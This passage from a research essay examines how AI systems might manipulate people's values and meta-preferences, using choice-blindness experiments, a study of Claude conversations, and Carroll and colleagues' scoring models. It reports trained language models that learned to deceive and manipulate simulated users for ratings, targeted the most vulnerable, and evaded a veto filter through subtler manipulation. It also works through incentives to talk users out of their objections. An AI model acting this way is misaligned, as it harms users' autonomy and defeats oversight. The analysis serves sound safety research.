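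The effect is weaker but still substantial for moral and political attitudes. Wu reports that people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps in such studies. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of 160 people during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants said how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the two main coalitions, such as that petrol taxes should go up. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other side and stuck it over the originals, altering an average of 6.8 answers per person. Participants then explained some of their supposed answers and could correct any that looked wrong.

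Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, usually saying they must have misread the question. Only one person suspected tampering. In the end, 92% accepted a summary score that placed them in the opposite political camp. People who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views were no better at spotting the changes.

When Hall and colleagues asked again about voting, people whose answers had been altered had shifted their voting intentions by an average of 16 points out of 100 towards the false score, compared with less than 2 points in the control group. One in ten switched sides completely. The paper's headline figure, that 48% were open to switching, is a broader measure that includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after.

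The result did not fully replicate in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports that a similar procedure there did not change voting intentions. People were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed anything wrong. Asking people how sure they are might therefore help detect manufactured endorsement that a yes-or-no question would miss.

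Hall and colleagues measured voting intentions in the same session as the trick, so they could not say how long the shift lasted. *Depolarizing American voters* used false feedback to make people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, and it claims only that the effect was at least momentary. Strandberg, Hall and others reported in 2018 that changes in political attitudes were still present a week later, especially among people who had argued for the false answers.

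Memory can change as well. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants who had not noticed an alteration later gave a different answer on a memory questionnaire 70% of the time, nearly always in the direction of the alteration. They changed only 19% of the answers the researchers had not altered.

The same blindness affects people whose judgements are used to train AI. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot replies and explain their choices. Four times per person, Wu secretly swapped the reply they had chosen for the one they had rejected. Participants caught 9% of the 200 swaps. One had preferred a reply that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. Shown the other reply, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". When answers to a final questionnaire are included, 40% of participants showed some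 awareness that something was wrong, but most of the swaps were still recorded as genuine preferences.

These experiments test opinions about faces, taxes and unfamiliar texts, not people's wishes for themselves. They also depend on a false record, which an AI assistant that keeps notes on its user could easily supply. If it falsely told Alice, "You said in January that you wanted to stop worrying about food," she might accept that and find good reasons for having said it. Her sincerity and her reasons would then be poor evidence that the wish had ever been hers.

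### Looking for regret in real conversations

Experiments like these can't show how often AI systems distort people's values in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion.

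In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those where users had apparently adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average where users had acted or judged in ways they came to regret.

The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". By contrast, most people who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them.

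For values, the researchers found no cases, which their scoring rules partly explain. The rules count a value judgement as distorted only if the user adopted a value from the AI and later expressed regret or disowned it because of the AI's influence. They exempt "genuine moral learning", in which the user reflects on the AI's view and feels that the new position authentically represents her values. Clarity or relief about the new perspective counts as a sign of legitimate development.

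The measure therefore includes an endorsement test. Alice's relief at having stopped worrying would count as one sign of healthy change. The rules also cover signs of a good process, such as whether the user pushed back. But an assistant that changed someone's values so thoroughly that she never objected would produce no cases under this measure.

Under the rules for beliefs, by contrast, a false belief counts even if the user is delighted with it, because the researchers judge it against the facts. They found hundreds of cases this way, most of them without regret. The rules for potential distortion of values don't require regret either, since they are based on whether users hand their moral judgements over to the AI. The researchers analysed 7,883 conversations with at least moderate potential of that kind. So the finding of zero depends heavily on what they chose to count, although it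 may also be that few of those users' values actually changed.

*Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that people may be distorted without knowing it and that its figures are probably too low. It examined each conversation separately, so it would miss anyone who regretted a change a month later and never told Claude.

### Telling real change from noise

If Alice did give a different answer a month later, that alone wouldn't show that anyone had influenced her, because people often answer the same question differently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They repeated six of the choices twice in every session and analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice,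 and were least consistent when the choice was difficult.

Some of these changes may have been real. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could mean they were tired and taking shortcuts, or that practice had shown them what they cared about most. An AI system should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers would need to know people's reasons, not just their choices.

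Noise also makes manufactured endorsement harder to find. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 users whether they want to become more interested in politics, and asks again three months later. If 100 of them would have changed their answer anyway and the platform's feed changed the answers of another 50, two-thirds of the changed answers are noise. A comparison group that didn't see the feed would show that the feed changed about 50 answers, but not which users gave them.

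Random changes should roughly cancel out across a large group, while a system that pushes people in one direction will shift the average. This is why the experiment on moral judgements could detect an effect with so few people. An endorsement test would have to determine whether a particular person's change of heart is real, which is much harder.

### Approval at the time, later and after disclosure

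Approval can mean that someone liked an interaction when it happened, that she is glad of its effects later, or that she is still glad once she knows how those effects came about. The research covers these very unevenly:

| | At the time | Later | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | Accepted the false score as their own | No follow-up | Many were surprised and curious in interviews |
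| Teng and colleagues | Found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing | Repeated their moral ratings, but not asked about approval | None reported |
| Shi and colleagues | Rated the five-minute conversations | Gave their preferred partner after 28 days, but not asked about approval | None reported |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Gave more thumbs-up than average | Regret counted only if voiced in the same conversation | None |

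Researchers have mostly measured whether people approve of an influence at the time. This is the least informative kind of approval, since people also rated a chatbot highly when it argued for a conspiracy theory. Researchers have shown that some changes last, but this doesn't show that people welcome them. Participants who still held their new moral views after two weeks might have been pleased, indifferent or annoyed to learn where those views came from.

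Approval after disclosure matters most, because only then are people judging what the system did. None of these studies measured it properly. Hall and colleagues came closest, but they interviewed people informally about the experiment and did not report asking again how they would vote. A better study would shift people's views, tell a random half of them exactly how, and then ask everyone whether they were glad of the change. If approval were much lower among those who were told, the others' approval would have been partly manufactured.

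### Defences against manufactured endorsement

The simplest defence is to record what people want to become before the system can influence them. If the designers had written down Alice's wishes in January, they would have had m₀ to compare with her answer in March. This helps only if the record is safe from tampering, which Hall and colleagues used to change people's minds. A company that stores its users' wishes could alter the record, or its software could summarise it badly. *Self-delivered misinformation* suggests that many users wouldn't notice, so an independent copy would be safer.

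A single early answer may also be noise, so it would be better to ask several times over a few weeks and average the answers. For someone who has used a feed for ten years, though, it is too late to record what she wanted before it influenced her. And a record that could never be revised would lock people into their earlier wishes. The record is more useful as a warning. If Alice's present wishes have moved far from her recorded ones, somebody should find out why before treating her consent as permission.

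Disclosure would expose some deceptions. The runner whose app exaggerated his speed could find out and decide whether he minded. But telling people about an influence doesn't necessarily remove it. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people picked between faces and then learned that their choices had been random. They still rated the "chosen" faces more highly than before. That was a small experiment about a trivial preference, but Teng and colleagues also cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues despite a warning about the bias.

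A person may learn how a system influenced her and still judge that influence by standards the system gave her. If the assistant has led Alice to think that worrying about food is vain, she may be grateful to it for curing her of the worry, whatever means it used. Disclosure is still useful because it lets people who object seek help or leave. It would work best if someone other than the assistant wrote it.

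Another defence is to wait before asking. Teng and colleagues cite evidence that people stop conforming to others' opinions within about three days, but their own results suggest that a chatbot's influence can last longer, so waiting a few days, or even two weeks, might not be enough. Waiting also does little good if the person keeps using the system. Alice would have to stop using her assistant while she waited, and the longer she waited, the more of its real benefits she would miss.

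Outside reviewers are useful because the system hasn't been talking to them. Alice's sister might notice that Alice has stopped caring about something that used to matter to her. But reviewers may substitute their own values for the person's. Most of them would probably tell the woman who wants to stay within five miles of her childhood home to take the distant job, and if their opinion settled the matter, her endorsement would no longer count. Reviewers are more reliable on questions of fact, such as whether the assistant gave false information, whether it or the woman raised the subject, and whether the record of her wishes is genuine.

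For a product with millions of users, much of this reviewing would have to be automatic, and AI reviewers can be influenced too. Wu tested 15 language models by telling them, falsely but calmly, that they had preferred the other of two replies. Nine almost never accepted this. But when Wu described a model's choice correctly and then pressed it to switch, the median model switched about 91% of the time, among the 13 with clean results. Newer models may resist pressure better, but an AI reviewer should still see the full transcript and not have to negotiate with the system it is checking.

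Reviewers could also look for manufactured endorsement across a population. A company could withhold a new feature from a random group of users for several months, then ask both groups what sort of people they would like to become. If the users with the feature were much keener on whatever it promotes than those without it, the company would know that the feature was changing their meta-preferences as well as their habits. A feature that taught people to appreciate poetry might produce the same result, so the company would still have to examine how the feature caused the change.

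## How meta-preferences change the predicted incentives to influence people

These defences take money and effort, and a company would need fewer of them if its system gained nothing by changing what people approve of. Whether it gains depends on how the designers define success, especially which version of the person judges the outcome.

### Which self keeps the score

Carroll and colleagues compare objectives that score the same events by the values of different selves. Current-self scoring uses the values the person has at each step. Initial-self scoring uses her starting values for every step, and final-self scoring uses her final values for every step. A designer who thinks one set of values is correct can also use it for every step, which makes the self who holds those values a privileged self.

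For Bob, who starts out natural, ten steps give these totals:

| Whose values count | Doing nothing | Always showing the content |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 100 | 800 |
| Initial self | 100 | −1,000 |
| Final self | 100 | 1,000 |
| Privileged self, if the designer picks natural Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| Privileged self, if the designer picks influenced Bob | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Constant influence over H steps scores 100(H − 2) under current-self scoring, while doing nothing scores 10H, so influence scores higher only when H is at least 3.

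Final-self scoring rewards influence even over a single step. If the system shows Bob the content once, he ends up influenced and values that step at 100. If it does nothing, he stays natural and values the step at 10. In his natural state, Bob would value being shown the content at −100, but final-self scoring doesn't count that valuation because his preferences have changed by the end of the step.

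Derek, the reluctant poet, is an extreme case. Carroll and colleagues calculate that the best policy under final-self scoring is to push him to write at every step except the last, and then stop. Stopping presumably raises the assistant's score by changing which self judges it. Once left alone, Derek goes back to dreaming of poetry, and he then rates highly the years of writing that he hated at the time.

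Carroll and colleagues match these objectives, with some simplification, to real training methods. A recommender that plans ahead to collect clicks uses something like current-self scoring, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare replies after reading them, which is closer to final-self scoring and may help explain why chatbots learn to flatter people or hide information from them. Developers use initial-self scoring when they learn someone's preferences once and then use those preferences to train a chatbot for long conversations. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an example of a privileged self.

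Initial-self scoring protects Bob only if he starts out natural. Suppose he starts as a conspiracy theorist and then loses interest for some unrelated reason. The system would still show him conspiracy content, which would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Remeasuring his preferences periodically might not help, because if the system had kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would say he wanted to remain one.

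A system can also cause lock-in by getting in someone's way. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who comes to like whichever job she does. She starts out caring only about serving soup, but she is about to drop an onion into a pot because it is on her way and helps the team. If she does, she will like both jobs equally and spend less time serving. A robot that goes by her initial preferences has an incentive to block her path to the pot, even when the onion would have raised the team's score. Under current-self scoring, the robot would instead have an incentive to get her to like handling onions, because each soup takes three onions and she would have more to enjoy. It could do this by blocking the plates until she gave up and learned to like onions.

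### Letting people score the change itself

None of these objectives includes natural Bob's view of becoming influenced Bob. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model "can only express preferences for AI influence implicitly". They suggest "allowing reward functions to evaluate transitions between different reward functions", which would let a person score the change from one self to another.

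Another of their examples shows why this might matter. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. The result is perfect by his initial values, so initial-self scoring favours it over leaving him alone. The same result scores −5 by his new values, because he is anxious and still falls short of his target. His initial values cover only how much he drinks. If he could also score the change from calm to anxious, he might reject it, which would be a preference-change preference.

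Carroll and colleagues leave this extension to others. The version worked out here for Bob is an illustration and not a result from their paper, and every number in it apart from Bob's original scores is invented. Each evaluative state θ gets a second scoring rule, M_θ(θ′, θ″), for how much the person in that state welcomes or minds a change from θ′ to θ″. Under current-self scoring, a step is then worth

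R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + M_θₜ(θₜ, θₜ₊₁)

Natural Bob assigns a value of −c to becoming a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob may be glad he became one, and if the designers count his approval, it has a value of b. The designers could also give natural Bob a veto, but the system might spend one step persuading him to drop it, which would reduce its reward by k. Doing nothing still gives a total reward of 10H over H steps, or 100 over ten steps.

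| Design | Total from influencing Bob | When influence pays over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No meta-preferences | 100(H − 2) | Always |
| Penalty for natural Bob's disapproval | 100(H − 2) − c | If c is below 700 |
| Penalty, plus a bonus for influenced Bob's approval | 100(H − 2) − c + b | If c is below 700 + b |
| Veto that Bob can drop | 100(H − 3) − k | If k is below 600 |
| Veto fixed at the start | Ruled out | Never |

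### Why a penalty may not be enough

With a penalty of c for influencing Bob, the system still gains by influencing him whenever c is below 90H − 200, where H is the number of steps it plans over. That limit is 700 for ten steps and 8,800 for a hundred. It grows with H because natural Bob's disapproval counts only once, while influenced Bob's enjoyment counts at every step. A system that plans far enough ahead therefore has an incentive to override any finite objection.

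Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple class of models in which a person can undergo one irreversible change. If a system can earn a higher average score per step after the change than without it, current-self scoring creates an incentive to influence the person once the horizon is long enough. A one-off penalty would not alter that conclusion, because it does not affect a long-run average.

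A designer could instead penalize the system for every step that Bob spends influenced. If the penalty is at least 90 points per step, influencing Bob never raises the system's total score, however long the horizon. But natural Bob would then still count for as long as the system ran, even if Bob had come to value the change for good reasons. This has much the same risk of lock-in as initial-self scoring.

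Another option, suggested by the influence budget in *Constructive Alignment*, is to cap the number of steps Bob may spend influenced at j. If the system influences him at all, its best plan is to leave him alone until near the end and then use all j steps, which earns 90j − 110 more than doing nothing. That is a loss of 20 if the cap is one step, but a gain of 70 if it is two. A cap limits how long Bob spends as a conspiracy theorist, but the system still has an incentive to make him one unless the cap is very tight.

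Counting influenced Bob's approval strengthens the incentive to influence him. If that approval is worth 300 points, the penalty for natural Bob's disapproval has to reach 1,000 points, rather than 700, to prevent the change over ten steps. The bonus can also create an incentive to influence him over fewer steps. Over two steps with no penalty, influencing Bob scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, so any bonus above 20 makes influencing him score higher. A designer might add such a bonus to reward changes that people are glad of afterwards, but the system can get it by influencing people to be glad of the change.

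Natural Bob could name a bigger number if he really minded being influenced, but influenced Bob could do the same in the other direction. If natural Bob sets his disapproval at 800 to stop the system, influenced Bob can set his approval at 200, which brings the net penalty down to 600 and gives the system an incentive to influence Bob again. Natural Bob then needs more than 800, and the two can keep raising their numbers indefinitely. The scores settle the dispute only if something outside the model fixes how much each Bob may claim. Carroll and colleagues answer a similar defence of current-self scoring, which holds that natural Bob's dislike of the content should grow with the horizon.

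### Vetoes that the system can lift

If a system can gain enough reward to outweigh any penalty, the obvious remedy is an absolute rule. Suppose the system is forbidden to show Bob the content while he objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist. If nothing could change his objection, doing nothing would be the best policy over any horizon.

But suppose the system can spend one step showing him posts that persuade him to drop his objection by arguing that only snobs look down on conspiracy theorists. He doesn't like the content any better yet, but he no longer minds becoming someone who does. The system loses k on that step and 100 the first time it shows him the content, then earns 100 on each of the remaining H − 2 steps. The total is 100(H − 3) − k, which over ten steps beats doing nothing for any k below 600.

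Without the veto, the system had no reason to change Bob's standards, because changing his tastes was enough. Now only his standards prevent it from earning several hundred more points. The designers wanted to protect his tastes, but they have given the system an incentive to change his meta-preferences as well. Bob may end up worse off than if they had done nothing, since he might then have kept disapproving of conspiracy theorists and returned to his old tastes.

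The designers could protect Bob's veto with another by asking whether he objects to losing his objection. If each added layer takes the system one more step to get past and deducts 50 points, it reduces the gain from influence by 150 points. Five layers would be enough over ten steps, but a hundred steps would require 59, and few people have even a fifth-order preference. This is a practical version of the regress that troubled Frankfurt's critics, because each new layer gives the system something else to change.

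Recording Bob's veto at the start and never updating it removes the system's incentive to persuade him to drop his objection. As with a record of Alice's wishes in January, the record has to be made before the system influences him, and if nobody may revise it, it can hold Bob to a wish he no longer has.

Asking again at intervals is a compromise. If the system checks Bob's veto once, after the fifth of ten steps, its best plan is to leave him alone for four steps, persuade him on the fifth and show him the content from the sixth. This earns 340 − k, so it is worthwhile for any k below 240. Moving the check to after the eighth step removes the incentive to persuade him, because too few steps remain to benefit from doing so. Late and infrequent checks are safer, but they hold Bob to an old wish for longer.

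### When the person welcomes the change

Suppose Diana's ordinary scores are identical to Bob's, but when she is tired, she would love to be someone who feels like exercising. She gives +w to the change and has no veto. The trainer earns 100(H − 2) + w by nudging her, so over three or more steps, every best policy changes her evaluative state. That is an influence incentive by definition, but there seems to be nothing wrong with it, because she wanted a trainer that would do this.

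In her case the meta-preference changes how we judge the nudging but not what the trainer does, since the trainer would have nudged her over that horizon even if w were zero. The veto does change behaviour, because a system that respects it will leave natural Bob alone and nudge Diana. Meta-preferences can therefore separate two cases that the original model has to treat alike, provided that the system cannot easily talk people out of their vetoes.

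The result still depends on whose values count. If only tired Diana's do, ten nudges are worth −1,000 and being left alone is worth 100, so nudging scores higher only if her wish to change is worth more than 1,100 to her. A passing thought that she ought to exercise more would not be enough. Franklin and colleagues' warning about weak meta-preferences would apply to her as it does to the football fan.

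### The same designs as causal diagrams

A causal influence diagram uses arrows to show which parts of a situation affect which others. Here D is the system's choice of policy and U is its score. P is Bob's later tastes, M is his later meta-preferences, and P₀ and M₀ are records of his tastes and meta-preferences from before the system interacted with him. In every design the system can affect Bob, so there are arrows from D to P and from D to M.

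A control incentive of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe is possible only along a directed path from D to U. For Bob's tastes the path would be D → P → U, and for his meta-preferences D → M → U. The designs differ in which of his states have an arrow into the score:

| Design | Arrows into the score | Control incentive possible on tastes? | Control incentive possible on meta-preferences? |
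|---|---|---|---|
| Current-self scoring alone | P → U | Yes | No |
| Penalty for natural Bob's disapproval | P → U, M₀ → U | Yes | No |
| Bonus for influenced Bob's approval | P → U, M → U | Yes | Yes |
| Veto that Bob can drop | P → U, M → U | Yes | Yes |
| Veto fixed at the start | P → U, M₀ → U | Yes | No |
| Scoring by original tastes alone | P₀ → U | No | No |

A veto counts as affecting the score because the system gets no score for content it may not show. Fixing the veto replaces the arrow from M with one from M₀, which the system can't influence. The path through Bob's tastes remains, since the system could still raise its score by changing tastes that his veto doesn't cover.

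The diagram also shows why the fixed record needs protection. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between what a system would benefit from controlling and what it can control. The system would get more reward if it could rewrite Bob's original veto, but it has no way to do so. If engineers let the system edit its own notes about Bob, they add an arrow from D to M₀ and give the system an incentive to rewrite the veto.

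The "No" entries for meta-preferences assume that Bob's standards don't affect his tastes, but in real people they often do. Someone who thinks gossip is beneath her may enjoy it less for that reason, and she might click more if a feed changed her mind. This effect adds an arrow from M to P, which creates the path D → M → P → U. Even a recommender designed without considering meta-preferences could then have an incentive to change them.

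The diagrams don't show quantities. Over ten steps, a penalty of 800 protects Bob and a penalty of 600 does not, but the diagram is the same for both. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives, and that causal diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. The diagrams also don't distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one, since Bob's and Diana's have the same arrows under the same design. This supports Ashton and Franklin's complaint that causal analysis alone is not enough.

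A control incentive also differs from the influence incentive that Carroll and colleagues define, and a system can have either without the other. Over two steps, current-self scoring gives the system no influence incentive, because doing nothing for Bob is best. His state on the second step still affects the score, since doing nothing for an influenced Bob would earn 110 points less than doing nothing for a natural one. The system therefore has a control incentive, and the best way to act on it is to leave him as he is. Conversely, if a recommender is scored by its users' original tastes, the posts they would have liked best might also make them less self-critical. Every best policy would then change the users, even though the change itself would not raise the score. Carroll and colleagues deliberately included such accidental influence in their definition because it can also do harm.

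If Bob's present meta-preferences affect what the system may do, the arrows form a path through them to its score. To remove the path, a designer who wants to respect Bob's wishes must either stop the system from affecting what he wants for himself or stop taking his present wishes into account. *An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that a system can be kept from affecting people's beliefs, because they can't give useful feedback on its output unless that output can affect what they believe. The same is probably true of meta-preferences, since someone who has talked to an assistant every day for a year will have learned things from it about what she wants to be like.

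### How much depends on the psychology

All these calculations depend on influenced Bob being easy to please. If he valued the content at 5 points a step, less than natural Bob gets from being left alone, influence would never increase the score under current-self scoring, and no veto would be needed. The calculations also require the scores of different selves to share one scale, as Pettigrew's weighted sum does. The more distinctive conclusions depend on what meta-preferences are like.

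Some people may have no meta-preferences on a given matter. If natural Bob has never considered what sort of person he wants to be, the system has no disapproval to count or veto to respect, so it still gains 700 points over ten steps by influencing him. People who had thought least about the matter would therefore get the least protection. A designer who pressed Bob for an opinion might create one.

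Even when people have clear meta-preferences, a system can respond only to some measurement of them, as it does with their ordinary scores. This adds another path, from the system's choice through Bob's reported veto to the system's score. The system may not need to change his mind. If a leading question on a consent screen gets him to tick "yes", then k is close to zero, because asking the question takes almost no effort.

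*Constructive Alignment* suggests a way to close that path. Its model separates the system's actions from the "interaction structure", which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions control that structure, so they could set the wording and timing of the consent question and prevent the system from changing either. But the system could still influence Bob in the weeks before he saw the question, as Alice's assistant did in February.

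The stability of meta-preferences matters too, but Ashton and Franklin's claim that they are more stable than ordinary preferences is not quite what a designer needs to know. The system will try to change them whenever trying is worthwhile. Suppose one attempt to talk Bob out of his veto costs 50 points and succeeds with probability q, and that the system leaves him alone for good if it fails. The attempt is worth making if

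q > (50 + 10) ÷ (90H − 290)

This means a success rate of just under 10% over ten steps and about 0.7% over a hundred. Someone who would resist 98 out of 100 such attempts has very stable meta-preferences by ordinary standards, but a system planning over a hundred steps would still gain on average by trying. Given how far five minutes with a chatbot moved people's moral ratings in Hong Kong, it would be unwise to assume the real success rate is lower than that.

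If nothing could change people's meta-preferences, a veto they were free to drop would be as safe as a fixed one, and neither would cause lock-in. It would be nearly as good if people revised their meta-preferences only for good reasons that the system did not influence. The design problem is harder when a person's standards respond both to her own experience and to a system that benefits from changing them, which is probably the usual case.

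### Whether trained systems act on these incentives

An incentive in this sense describes the best policies, which training may not find. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training finds them by training language models to get good ratings from simulated users. According to *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a post about the study, another model rated each reply from the user's perspective on a ten-point scale. When a user wanted advice about doing something harmful, a third model predicted whether the user would do it. The trained models reliably learned to deceive and manipulate users for better ratings. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll gives an example in which the model plans to make quitting sound like a bad idea, leave out the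 negative consequences and emphasize the benefits.

The study used simulated users and measured what the models did to get good ratings, not whether anyone's meta-preferences changed. But its results bear on how well a veto would work. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A system that users could veto might likewise learn to target only those who were easiest to talk out of a veto, even if most users' standards were stable. If 2% of a test group of 1,000 people were vulnerable, 20 people would be at risk, but the average result might look fine.

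The researchers also tried something like a veto, using a second language model to reject problematic conversations during training. According to the post, this did not always work and sometimes encouraged subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language might not detect this manipulation either. These models were from 2024, but the preference model examined in *Who's in Charge?* suggests that the pressure they responded to still exists.
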